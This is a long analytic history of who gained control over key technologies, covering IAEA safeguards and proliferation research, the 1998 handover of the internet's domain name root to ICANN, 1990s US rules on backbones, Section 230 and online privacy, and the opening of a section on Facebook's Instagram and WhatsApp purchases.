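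Having an agency already in place helped the negotiators of the NPT, who could assign verification to a body with trained inspectors and several years of practice. Persuading governments to create one in the same treaty would have been much harder. The advantage is less clear in Iraq. The agency's first team arrived six weeks after the Security Council's resolution, but the same resolution created a new commission for chemical and biological weapons, so victorious powers could also set up a new inspection body when they needed one.

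The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had agreed to supply before the agency existed, in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use.

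Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann with *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Kroenig's research had pointed to a narrower danger, that of countries receiving help with bomb designs or with plants that make fissile material. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that power programmes add technical skill but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

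Another difficulty is that suppliers do not choose their customers at random. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann himself found that strategic interests guided them much more than worries about proliferation did. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries face a hostile neighbour. Half of those 20, and one in eight of the other 80, would start a bomb programme whether or not anyone sold them a reactor. If suppliers help 16 of the threatened countries and 24 of the others, then 11 of the 40 countries that got help start a programme (28%), compared with 9 of the 60 that did not (15%). Help appears to nearly double the risk, although in this example it has no effect. Fuhrmann allowed for known threats in his analysis, but nobody can measure a leader's private intention to build a bomb, and that intention might also be why the leader asked for a reactor.

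Fuhrmann is probably right that civilian nuclear help has made some bombs easier to build, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the blame belongs to the exporting governments, because nearly all the help went through bilateral deals that they would have made without the IAEA. The agency's fault was that it could not object to these deals. Fischer points out that its staff had no authority to ask why France was selling Iraq a powerful reactor for which it had virtually no civilian use.

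### Whose control did the agency limit?

The agency reduced American control over other countries' civilian programmes. In the early 1960s American officials were responsible for checking American-supplied reactors in Japan. The agency's international staff later took over these checks, under a Board that included the Soviet Union and India. The United States kept some control, since it could still refuse to sell fuel.

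The agency helped to keep control of nuclear weapons concentrated, because the more successfully it stops them from spreading, the fewer governments have them. Every country that accepted full safeguards left decisions about these weapons to the countries that already had them. More than 180 had done so by 1997, and most presumably thought this safer than a world in which all their neighbours were armed. The great powers already had their lead in nuclear weapons when the founders agreed the Statute in 1956, and neither Washington nor Moscow would have signed one that threatened it.

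1958 is the better candidate for a missed window. Cole wanted the United States to put its nuclear exports to Western Europe under the agency's safeguards, and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission supported him. Eisenhower had both men's advice but decided against it, and only that decision would have had to change. The agency might then have had inspectors in West Germany twenty years sooner, and Soviet support for safeguards before 1963. The proposal's workability was doubtful, because the Board had not yet agreed on any general rules for inspection and the Europeans might have bought British reactors instead. But they badly wanted American help, and America's other partners gave in to the same demand a few years later.

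## Who gained control of the internet's naming system in 1998, and could it have gone otherwise?

In 1998 the US government handed everyday management of the internet's naming system to ICANN, a new private corporation in California. The government kept the final say for another 18 years, and Network Solutions, the company that sold .com names, kept the most valuable part of the business. This arrangement needed much less diplomacy than the IAEA, which dozens of governments had to agree to create, because by the mid-1990s the United States already controlled the naming system through a few research contracts.

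### Looking up a name

Computers on the internet find one another by number, and the domain name system translates memorable names into those numbers. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the example www.ecommerce.gov. A lookup works through the name from right to left. The user's computer queries a nearby server, usually the internet provider's. If that server has no stored answer, it queries one of thirteen root servers to find the computers that keep the records for .gov. It then queries one of those computers to find ecommerce.gov's own server, which supplies the number.

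All thirteen root servers answer from copies of one file, called the root. It lists every ending, such as .gov or .fr, and the computers that hold the records for that ending. In 2000 it had about 250 entries. If an ending is missing from the file, almost nobody can reach the names under it. Whoever edits the file can therefore create a business by adding an ending, or cut off most of a country's websites and email by deleting its ending. The editor can also set conditions for a listing, which companies that sell names have little choice but to accept.

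Nobody has to use this root file. By 1996 groups such as AlterNIC were running rival roots with extra domain endings, but only people who changed their settings could see them. The most common naming software came with the addresses of the standard root servers already filled in, and few operators changed them. A name is of little use unless other people can reach it, so everyone had a reason to stay with the root that everyone else used. The editor's power was limited because it depended on others continuing to use the file. If the US government had deleted an enemy's country code, the operators of the three root servers outside the United States would probably have stopped copying the American file.

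### Control before 1998

The single file at the top was a by-product of organising names as a tree, which has one root. In 1973 Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the early network's information centre, kept a handwritten directory of its sites. Malcic describes how engineers then spent a decade looking for names that would not depend on which machine was installed where. They settled on a tree of general categories to leave room for growth, and it began operating in December 1984 with .com, .org, .edu, .gov and .mil.

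Jon Postel looked after the naming system. According to Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky, in *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary*, he proposed as a graduate student in 1972 that the network appoint a "numbering czar", and he soon had the job. He took it with him to the University of Southern California, where the Defense Department paid for the work. From 1988 the operation was called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), though it was never a legal body. Postel decided which domain endings existed and who would run each country's. He relied on a list of codes from the International Organization for Standardization to avoid ruling on what counted as a country.

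At the end of 1992, the National Science Foundation, a US research agency, hired Network Solutions to register names and maintain the root file. Registration was free to users until September 1995, when the foundation let the company charge $50 a year per name, with 30% going to a fund for the internet. The company had no competitor in .com, and at a million names the fee would leave it $35 million a year for a service the foundation had expected to cost about $1 million.

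It was unclear who had final authority over the root. In March 1997 a firm called PGP Media asked Network Solutions to add about 530 endings to it. Network Solutions said that it needed IANA's approval, and PGP Media sued. IANA then denied having any authority over Network Solutions, and said that it could not create endings without a consensus among internet users. Network Solutions turned to the National Science Foundation, which told it in June not to add any. The company obeyed, so the US government had final authority in practice, although Congress had never passed a law giving it that power.

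### The Geneva plan

By then Postel and his allies had a plan that would have moved much of the system to Switzerland. In 1996 he had proposed up to 150 new endings, divided among as many as 50 competing companies. Other engineers objected, so that autumn IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit body close to the engineers, set up the International Ad Hoc Committee to find a more acceptable plan. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization, took part.

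In February 1997, the committee proposed adding seven new domain endings and splitting two jobs that Network Solutions combined. A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending, while a registrar sells names to the public. The ITU later explained that, under the plan, competing registrars around the world would sell names in every new ending, and their consortium would hire a neutral operator to run the registry. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Formation of ICANN* adds that .com, .org and .net would also have become shared resources, which would have ended Network Solutions' monopoly.

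The ITU hosted the signing conference in Geneva that spring. Satyendra (1997) counted 150 delegates from telephone companies, government departments and private firms, and Crocker's *a view of Geneva meeting* (1997) reports that about 80 organisations signed. In his speech *Internet Governance* (1997), Tarjanne, the ITU's secretary-general, called the approach "voluntary multilateralism". Governments would have had little control, even though the ITU hosted the conference. The oversight committee had twelve seats, listed in Stanford University's *Members of the POC*. Three technical bodies held six of them, the registrars held two, and the two UN agencies and a trademark association held one each. The last went to the ITU as keeper of the signed agreement.

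Businesses complained that engineers had dominated the process and rushed it, and trademark owners thought the plan burdened them. The Domain Name Rights Coalition (1997), which spoke for small firms and individuals, protested that it made them "second-class citizens of the Internet". These complaints mattered less than a gap in the plan, which, as Snyder and colleagues point out, dealt with new domain endings but not with who controlled the root servers.

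On 1 July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the naming system. The department asked for public comments the next day, which took the decision away from the committee. The registrars kept preparing. John Gilmore, who worked on the project and sat on the Internet Society's board with Postel, gives a partisan but detailed account in *Jon Postel's papers*, reproduced by Carpenter (2025). By his account, almost a hundred registrars joined, each paying tens of thousands of dollars, and a contractor built a registry in San Francisco. About a dozen registrars were running test transactions, and all they still needed was seven new lines in the root file.

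### Postel moves the root servers

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the root servers that neither the government nor Network Solutions controlled. He asked them to copy the root file from IANA's machine instead of Network Solutions' main server in Virginia. Eight servers switched, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, though Tech Monitor reported five at the time. Users noticed nothing, because both machines held the same file.

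Gilmore says that Postel wanted a way round Network Solutions, which he feared would refuse to accept the seven new endings. Postel told the press that he was testing whether the root could move smoothly, as the government's forthcoming plan would require. Simon (2002) doubts this in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*. He obtained the original messages from Postel a week later, and the one that started the switch refers to "a small step" in a transition but mentions neither a test nor a return to the old arrangement. Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on internet policy, told Simon in a taped interview that Postel had suggested the word "test" on the telephone to save face.

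Magaziner had called to demand that Postel undo the change. According to Gilmore, Magaziner threatened that Postel would never work on the internet again. Postel gave way, and on 3 February he told the operators to return to the old server.

Postel could probably have split the root, but he could not have taken it over. If he had held out and added the seven endings, eight servers would have listed them, but the other five, which belonged to the government or Network Solutions, would not. If lookups went to the thirteen servers at random, about 62% of requests for a new ending would have succeeded, and the rest would have returned an error saying it did not exist. Few businesses would have bought names that failed so often. Postel's university also depended on government contracts.

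The episode hurt the engineers' case. Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, said the department was "very concerned" (Associated Press, quoted in Donelan, 2003, *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core*). The engineer Randy Bush (2002) later wrote that the test convinced Washington and the big companies "that the engineers could not be trusted". The government's plan came out two days after Postel's email, but it had been in preparation for months, so the test did not cause it.

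### From the Green Paper to ICANN

Magaziner had wanted a private body for some time. In a recollection published by ICANN, he describes a week of conflicting demands, which he dates to January 1996. The Defense Department's research agency wanted to drop IANA's contract, and the university wanted to escape the lawsuits. The ITU demanded to take over the internet. Members of Congress insisted that the United States should never give it up, and a European delegation threatened separate rules for Europe. In response, he sketched a non-profit corporation that governments would advise but not control.

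The Green Paper of 30 January 1998, the first public version of the plan, proposed a corporation to run the naming system, five new domain endings, and US government oversight until September 2000 at the latest. Network Solutions would keep .com, .org and .net. The paper drew more than 650 comments. Many people outside the United States disliked the US government handing out new endings, and others objected that Network Solutions would stay dominant.

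In June the department replaced it with the White Paper, a policy statement without the force of law. The White Paper left decisions about new domain endings to the future corporation, which was to have its headquarters in the United States and a board drawn from around the world, with no government officials on it. Burr told Congress that support for a private non-profit was nearly unanimous. NTIA reports that only a small number of commenters wanted the UN or the ITU in charge, and that another small number wanted the US government to stay. The commenters included foreign governments, but people who write to an American agency about domain names are not a representative sample of the world's public.

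The White Paper invited internet users to form the corporation themselves, and the department received five proposals. Postel and his lawyer wrote the successful one, for ICANN, and recruited most of its board in private, which angered many people who had spent the summer debating the matter in open meetings. Postel was to be ICANN's chief technical officer, but he died on 16 October after heart surgery, and ICANN lost the one person nearly everyone trusted. The department signed an agreement with ICANN on 25 November.

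Network Solutions did not recognise ICANN's authority for another year. It had bargaining power because a badly drafted contract gave it an arguable claim to own the database of .com customers, and because it could threaten to set up its own root. In November 1999 the company, ICANN and the department settled the dispute in a package of agreements. Network Solutions accepted ICANN's authority and promised not to run a rival root. In return it kept the .com registry for at least four more years, collecting $6 to $9 a year on each name, whichever registrar sold it.

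| Power | Before 1998 | After November 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing new endings | Postel, if US agencies did not object | ICANN, with the Commerce Department's approval |
| Editing the root file | Network Solutions | Network Solutions, with the department's written approval for each change |
| Running the .com registry | Network Solutions | Network Solutions |
| Selling .com names | Network Solutions | Network Solutions and competitors accredited by ICANN |

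ICANN could now set terms for everyone who bought a .com, .org or .net name, though it described its work as technical coordination. Owners had to make their own names, addresses and telephone numbers public. If a trademark holder complained, the owner had to accept arbitration by a firm the complainant picked from ICANN's list. The Commerce Department could end its agreement with ICANN on 120 days' notice, so ICANN had reason to keep the US government satisfied.

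### Later openings

The first chance to change this settlement came from ICANN's own rules. Before approving the corporation, the Commerce Department had insisted that the public help choose its board. Members were originally going to elect half the directors, but ICANN delayed, cut the number to five, and held a worldwide online election in 2000. The winners included two outspoken critics, Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. Milton Mueller wrote an early history of the contest, *Ruling the Root*, and took part in many of the later debates. He told Hendrix (2025), for *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the other directors shut the critics out of decisions and that ICANN abolished the elections in 2002.

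The public election passed the first three tests for an open window but failed the fourth because it did not last. ICANN's board could abolish the election because it controlled the bylaws. The US government had the power to object, but it renewed ICANN's contract in 2003.

At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in two sessions in 2003 and 2005, other governments raised the concern that ICANN was supposedly private but answered to the United States government. The United States refused to give way, and the summit produced a discussion forum with no power over the root. In 2009 the Commerce Department let its original agreement with ICANN lapse, giving up the right to dismiss the corporation, but it kept the contract for IANA's work and its power to approve changes to the root.

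The pressure grew at an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012, where many governments pushed for binding international rules on the internet. Fifty-five countries refused to sign the resulting treaty. According to Mueller, American officials concluded that their special role at ICANN undermined their argument against government control. Then in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance. This made American stewardship of anything on the internet harder to defend, even though the surveillance had nothing to do with the root. That October the heads of ICANN and the main technical bodies jointly called for ICANN's functions to be globalised faster.

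In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN first had to rewrite its bylaws to make its board more accountable. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried unsuccessfully to stop the transfer, arguing that it would hand the internet to Russia and China. American oversight ended on 1 October 2016, sixteen years after the White Paper's deadline. In *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, Mueller argues that the delay provoked conflicts over sovereignty, but he also finds that ICANN nearly destroyed itself in its first five years. An earlier handover might therefore have gone badly.

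ICANN is still a California corporation, so American courts have jurisdiction over it. The US government now argues its case in ICANN's advisory committee of governments, where in June 2025 it opposed expanding the list of domain name endings too broadly, according to the trade reporter Kevin Murphy (2025).

### Could 1996–98 have gone otherwise?

The Geneva plan did well on the first test because it was detailed, registrars had paid to join, and the software worked. It failed the second because it needed the US government's consent and did not get it. Network Solutions alone could not have stopped the plan, since the company had obeyed the government's order in June 1997 and would probably have obeyed the opposite order.

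The committee revised its plan after the first complaints, but to win Washington over it would also have needed to give business more seats, reduce the role of UN agencies and probably put its headquarters in the United States. The plan would then have looked much like ICANN, and the main difference would have been speed. Seven new domain endings could have opened in 1998, giving .com competition while it was smaller, whereas ICANN had added none for general use by early 2000.

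An intergovernmental arrangement had a much worse chance. The ITU wanted to run the naming system, but the White House, Congress, the engineers and most of the companies were against it, and the ITU had opposed the internet's technical standards for a decade. This option would probably have failed even if one of these obstacles had been removed.

The monopoly on .com is a better candidate for a missed opportunity. Network Solutions' agreement was due to expire in September 1998. The government could have insisted that a neutral operator take over the registry, as the Geneva plan proposed, and only a few officials would have had to decide differently. Commenters had warned them that the Green Paper would entrench the company. An organisation tied to the Internet Society later took over .org, which showed that a working registry could change hands. The officials feared that Network Solutions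 would fight in court or start its own root, and they had put stability first among their principles. That was a real risk, though by starting its own root the company would have risked losing a very profitable business if users didn't follow it.

Washington could have acted much more easily in 1995. When the National Science Foundation let Network Solutions charge fees, it could have stated in the same amendment that the public owned the customer database. Gilmore reports that a defence contractor bought the company that year for $4.7 million. Five years later it changed hands for billions, at least four hundred times as much. Hardly anyone foresaw this rise in value, and as late as 1994 Postel had written that new general endings were extremely unlikely. This is the dilemma that Collingridge described, but a clause about ownership would have required no forecast, only the ordinary care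 due when a government gives a contractor a monopoly.

### Was a public settlement lost?

Some legal scholars think the important loss in 1998 was public accountability. An American agency that makes rules must give notice, hear comments and defend its decisions in court. A private corporation has almost none of these duties, even when it uses power an agency has given it. In 2000, Froomkin argued in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that the Commerce Department had used ICANN to avoid these duties, violating either administrative law or the Constitution. He proposed dividing authority over domain endings among the department and a group of "policy partners" in several countries. Today, CircleID's *Public Interest and Root* makes the related argument that the root is a global public trust and that ICANN should follow principles of public law.

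ICANN's defenders reply that its private status kept governments from using the naming system to control content. If a UN body had controlled the root, a majority of governments might have made listings depend on rules about what people could publish. The demands at Dubai make this fear reasonable. But governments that want to censor the internet can already order providers on their own territory to block sites, and many do. Denying governments control of the root prevented only the rarer case of several governments imposing their rules on users everywhere.

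The critics are right about accountability, and the fate of the public elections is their best evidence. Their claim that a chance was lost is weaker, because the Geneva plan, the only alternative with an organisation behind it, would also have created a mostly private body dominated by engineers and registrars. A more realistic missed chance was for Washington to write duties into its 1998 agreement with ICANN, such as independent review and a ban on the board abolishing its own elections. ICANN needed that agreement badly and would have had little choice but to accept. The government asked for comparable reforms in 2014 and got them.

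### What the root could not control

The root is central to the naming system, but it provides very little control over the internet. It holds no web pages and carries no messages. It lists only endings such as .com, so it can't be used to remove an individual site, whose name is in a registry's files. When someone visits facebook.com, the root is needed only to find the records for .com, and a stored copy of that information usually makes even this step unnecessary. Mueller recalls that people nevertheless fought so hard over domain names because they saw them as the one central point of control over the internet.

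A company could therefore grow to dominate online life without any influence over the root, and ICANN could do nothing to stop it. Facebook needed only one ordinary domain name, which it could buy from any registrar. Its owners' power came from its users and the data they left there, and the relevant rules, such as those on liability and privacy, were outside ICANN's remit.

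## Why did the United States leave internet services lightly regulated in the 1990s?

ICANN could not make rules on how networks connect, who is liable for what users post, or what companies may do with personal data. American officials settled all three questions between 1990 and 2001, before Facebook existed. The internet had 16 million users in 1995 (Kende 2015, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*). Officials had stricter options each time, but both parties favoured deregulation in telecommunications, and few politicians wanted to risk stunting such a fast-growing industry.

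### Handing over the backbone

The National Science Foundation had paid since 1986 for NSFNET, the main American "backbone", a long-distance network that carries traffic between smaller ones. NSFNET allowed only traffic that supported research and education, so companies began building their own backbones for other traffic. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), one foundation official, Stephen Wolff, largely set the policy for privatising NSFNET because demands on the network changed faster than Congress could act.

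Wolff's first major decision went badly. In 1990 the foundation's contractors (IBM, the telephone company MCI and Merit, a Michigan university consortium) created a company called ANS to run NSFNET. That September, Wolff agreed to let ANS connect commercial customers too, but nobody told the public for about a year. He required, among other conditions, that these customers pay the full average cost of their connections. In *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* (1994), the journalist Gordon Cook doubted that anyone was enforcing the conditions. Kesan and Shah report in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* that a rival's chief executive told Congress the deal was like "giving a federal park to K-mart", a discount chain. ANS also refused to join the exchange where its competitors swapped traffic, and agreed only in June 1992, after a congressional hearing.

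By then the foundation had decided to replace its backbone with several competing commercial ones that would connect at public exchange points. It asked for comments on a draft and received more than 200 pages. A NASA manager wanted performance standards for the exchange points and thought leaving them out would be "sheer negligence". Mitch Kapor of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wanted a guarantee that large networks would connect with small ones on fair terms. He had suggested that the science foundation write this duty into its contracts, that a regulator such as the Federal Communications Commission impose it, or that the networks sign binding agreements with one another.

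The foundation adopted neither idea. It made the regional networks buy service from commercial backbones, and in 1994 it chose telephone companies to run most of the exchange points. Networks could install equipment there but did not have to trade traffic with anyone. The foundation shut down its own backbone on 30 April 1995 and stopped sponsoring the exchange points the next year.

Kesan and Shah illustrate why a duty to connect matters with the example of a city that has two unconnected telephone companies. If one company has 90% of the subscribers, almost everyone will want to join it, because a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it (the network effect). If the companies have to connect, a subscriber to either can call the subscribers of both, and the larger company loses that advantage.

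The exchange points soon became congested. Sprint's backbone carried 2.5 billion bits per second, but the fastest link at the exchange point Sprint managed carried 45 million. The largest networks connected to each other privately instead, and in 1997 one of them, UUNET, stopped exchanging traffic free of charge with smaller networks. By 2000 five companies controlled 80% of the American backbone.

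Kapor's rule would probably have helped smaller carriers, and the foundation could have insisted on it while it still had contracts to award. The rule is much less likely to have changed which companies came to dominate the services that ran over the network. None of the five backbone companies became a leader in search or social media, and the largest, MCI WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Thousands of local companies were selling internet access, so a company could launch a website and reach the public without owning a backbone. Reason magazine's review of a history by the economist Shane Greenstein credits privatisation with bringing the internet to more people and encouraging new services.

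Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii proposed a more ambitious alternative in June 1994. His bill would have reserved up to 20% of the capacity of new telecommunications networks for non-commercial use, according to a newspaper report archived by Elon University. The idea had more support than Kesan and Shah suggest when they write that everybody dismissed it. Current's *Inouye bill would reserve capacity on infohighway* lists the National Education Association, the Consumer Federation of America and the US Catholic Conference among dozens of groups that signed the proposal behind it. Current also reported that senators then put a weaker version, reserving up to 5%, into a broader communications bill. That bill's sponsor gave up on it in September, blaming opposition from the regional telephone companies.

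Reserved capacity would have guaranteed schools and charities a place on the network, but capacity soon became plentiful anyway. They would still have had to compete for users' attention, which remained scarce.

Almost nobody in Washington opposed privatisation itself. Kesan and Shah point out that four telephone companies gave the Democratic Party $90,000 on the day in December 1992 when Vice-President-elect Al Gore said the private sector would build and pay for "information highways". The money probably made little difference, since a leading computer scientist had told Congress in 1988 that any government network would eventually pass to the industry.

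### Who answers for what users post

American libel law traditionally held a publisher, such as a newspaper, responsible for everything it printed, but held a distributor, such as a bookshop, responsible only if it knew or had reason to know what was in the book. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an online service that did not review messages before they appeared, as a distributor.

Prodigy, a competitor, removed offensive messages because it wanted to attract families. In 1994 an anonymous user of one of its message boards called the brokerage Stratton Oakmont a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The firm sued Prodigy, and in May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher. R Street's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media* calls the result the "moderator's dilemma", because a service that tried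 to remove harmful posts was liable for any it missed and would have been safer doing nothing.

Two congressmen, the Republican Christopher Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote an amendment to reverse the ruling, and the House passed it by 420 votes to 4. The Senate preferred a proposal by James Exon of Nebraska to make it a crime to expose minors to indecent material online. Negotiators put both into the Communications Decency Act, part of the Telecommunications Act of February 1996. The following year the Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency rules because they violated freedom of speech, but the protection that the Cox-Wyden amendment gave companies remained in force.

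Cox and Wyden's text, known as Section 230, has two main clauses. The first bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Victims can still sue the person who wrote the post, and the section does not protect services from federal criminal law or copyright law. Bhagwat (2025), in *Some Ways Forward*, points out that it also does not protect a company from claims about the design of its own product.

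The first clause mentions publishers but not distributors, so a court could still have held a service responsible for posts it knew about. Kenneth Zeran asked a court to do this. In April 1995, days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the dead. The advertisements gave the telephone number of Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. At the worst point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, which removed the first advertisement, but more appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly.

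In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran had complained. The judges feared that if any complaint could lead to a lawsuit, services would delete whatever anyone objected to. Other courts followed the ruling, and so, without any vote in Congress, it did much to end the alternative of holding services liable once they had been notified. Congress chose that alternative for copyright in 1998, under pressure from the entertainment industry. A site that hosts pirated material keeps its protection only if it removes the material when the owner complains.

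### Did Section 230 favour the largest companies?

Stanger (2024), in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, calls Section 230 the foundation of Facebook's advertising business and argues for repeal. A platform can host any number of posts, promote the ones that hold people's attention and sell advertising beside them, without paying for most of the harm those posts cause. Newspapers compete for the same advertisers but have to check what they print. The saving grows with the number of posts, so the biggest platforms save the most.

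However, the section protects a hobbyist's forum on the same terms, and the hobbyist may need it more. Suppose that without it every site had to spend $5 million a year on lawyers and filtering software, plus one cent per user on moderators. A site with a million users would spend $5.01 per user, while a site with a billion would spend 1.5 cents. Bhagwat argues more generally that regulation raises barriers to entry, especially for start-ups.

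Which platforms liability would hurt most depends on how legal costs grow with size. It could hurt the largest platforms most if a libel seen by a hundred million people led to enormous damages, but experience with copyright suggests that the fixed costs matter more. Veoh, a small video site, won in court against Universal Music but went bankrupt in 2010 after years of legal bills. YouTube survived a billion-dollar copyright claim from the media company Viacom because Google had bought it and could afford both the lawyers and software to detect copied videos. Stanger notes that Facebook advertised in 2021 for an update of the 1996 Telecommunications Act. The advertisement may have been mostly public relations, but a company that thought new rules would ruin it probably wouldn't have run it.

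Repealing Section 230 now would therefore probably strengthen the incumbents. If Congress had not passed it in 1996, the early advantage would have gone to services with money for lawyers, such as Prodigy, which IBM and the retailer Sears had founded, and AOL. Sites that relied on users' posts might all have stayed smaller, but that would not necessarily have meant more competition among them.

### The privacy law that nearly had a majority

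On 1 July 1997, the day he ordered the privatisation of the domain name system, President Clinton published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which Ira Magaziner had led the work on. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Where government had to act, it was to keep the rules minimal and predictable. On privacy, the administration supported industry self-regulation but warned that it might have to step in if that failed.

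The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, checked whether self-regulation was working. In its first survey, in 1998, it found that 92% of commercial websites collected personal information and only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, which Congress passed that year. For adults, it gave the industry more time to regulate itself, both then and in 1999.

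The FTC ran another survey in February and March 2000, which it reported in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). It drew on American commercial sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and took a random sample of 335 as well as 91 of the 100 busiest. One group of staff checked what each site collected and printed any privacy statements. A second group looked for cookies from other companies (cookies are small files that let a company recognise a returning browser). A third group compared the statements with four principles that governments had been developing since 1973:

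- notice of what a site collects and why;
- choice about further uses of the data;
- access to one's own data;
- security.

| Finding | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected information that could identify a person | 97% | 99% |
| Posted any statement about privacy | 88% | 100% |
| Met the standards for notice and choice* | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four principles, at least in part* | 20% | 42% |
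| Displayed the seal of a self-regulatory scheme | 8% | 45% |
| Let other companies place cookies | 57% | 78% |

*Share of the sites that collected identifying information.

The staff graded leniently, giving a site credit for access if it let people correct a single item, often just an email address. Even so, of the 324 sites in the random sample that collected personal information, only about 65 followed all four principles. But the staff could judge only what sites disclosed, so a site that protected its users' data without saying so got no credit.

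In May the Commission voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law that would make the four principles compulsory for consumer websites and have an agency write the detailed rules. Orson Swindle dissented, calling the report "embarrassingly flawed" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*). Thomas Leary, the other dissenter, agreed that some legislation was appropriate but thought that clear notice alone would usually be enough (*Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*). Four of the five commissioners therefore wanted a law of some kind. So did most members of the Senate Commerce Committee who attended a hearing that week, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*.

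Congress did not pass an online privacy law before the November 2000 election. George W. Bush then appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, who announced in October 2001 that the Commission would enforce existing laws more vigorously instead of seeking a new one. He doubted that anyone yet knew how to write a good privacy law, and pointed to the unreadable notices that banks had just sent to millions of customers under a financial privacy act. The attacks of 11 September had also shifted Congress's attention to security. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a privacy bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

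Of the rules that Washington turned down in this period, this one came closest to passing the four tests. The Commission had described the main provisions, and the children's law showed that Congress could pass such rules and that they could last. Officials also understood the danger, since the FTC warned that most sites could already build profiles of identifiable people. Whether Congress would have accepted the law over the industry's objections is less clear. The Commission made its task harder by waiting until six months before an election to ask for the law. If it had asked for a general law in 1998, supporters would have had two more years to work out a compromise, perhaps starting with the notice rule that Leary favoured.

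### What stricter rules did in Europe

The European Union adopted stricter rules on privacy and liability. Its data protection directive of 1995 required companies to have a legal ground for using personal data, gave people a right to see and correct their data, and required each country to have an independent supervisor. The e-commerce directive of 2000 adopted roughly the rule that Zeran had wanted, protecting a service that hosted users' posts from liability only if it did not know a post was illegal or acted quickly once it knew.

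American companies came to dominate in Europe anyway. Google's share of searches passed 90% in most European countries, and Facebook became the leading social network. Rules of this kind were therefore not enough to prevent concentration.

Europe's privacy rules might have done more if the United States had also adopted them. American companies grew large at home under American rules and then expanded abroad. Europe also enforced its rules weakly. Its data protection directive restricted sending personal data to countries without adequate protection, but in 2000 the EU agreed to let American companies qualify by promising to follow a set of principles. Fines were small. In 2018 Britain fined Facebook £500,000, equal to about six minutes of the company's revenue at the time, for failing to protect users' data. This was the largest fine the old law allowed.

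The American rules do not fully explain concentration either. AOL, Yahoo and MySpace all lost leading positions while Section 230 was in force and the United States had no general privacy law. Light regulation helped the growth of services that relied on users' posts and data, but it did not determine that so few companies would end up with most of the users. Network effects and the purchase of rivals are more direct causes.

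A privacy law might even have helped the largest companies against smaller ones. A company that owns a search engine, an email service and a video site can collect plenty of data itself, while a small advertising firm has to get data from others. Much would have depended on whether companies needed permission before using data for a new purpose or could go ahead until someone objected, a question the Commission had left open. But concentrated control also includes what a dominant company may do to the people who depend on it, and an American law with serious penalties could have limited what Facebook did with its users' data even if the company had grown just as large. The law would not have stopped Facebook from buying its competitors, which was a matter for merger review.

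## Could the growth of Facebook's power have been stopped in 2012 or 2014?

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 for a nominal $1 billion and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. American regulators reviewed both purchases, British regulators the first, and the European Commission the second. They allowed both without conditions. Stopping either purchase would have required a different decision by a few officials and probably the agreement of a judge, but no new statute or treaty.

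### How an early lead becomes dominance

People join a social network mainly because of who is already on it. Suppose Ana has 70 friends on Facebook and 10 on a new rival, and each friend's presence is worth one point to her. If she is going to use only one service, the rival must offer her something else worth more than 60 points. If she picks Facebook, her friends have one more reason to pick it too. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2021), from its lawsuit against the company, argues that for this reason even a better product often fails against an established network.

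People choosing a social network usually care much more about whether their friends use it than about its total number of users. When Facebook opened in 2004, only Harvard students could join, and Friendster and Myspace were already running. Facebook was tiny, but it soon had many of the people a Harvard student wanted to reach. It spread from campus to campus, opened to the public in 2006 and had almost 850 million monthly users by the end of 2011.

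Network effects protect the leader less when people can use two services at once. Suppose the rival's photo tools are worth 15 to Ana and her ten friends there add another 10, for a total of 25. Facebook is worth 70 to her, but both apps are free, so she will install the rival as well if that 25 outweighs the bother of a second app. A service that does something new can build a network this way from people who never leave Facebook, and later add Facebook's features.

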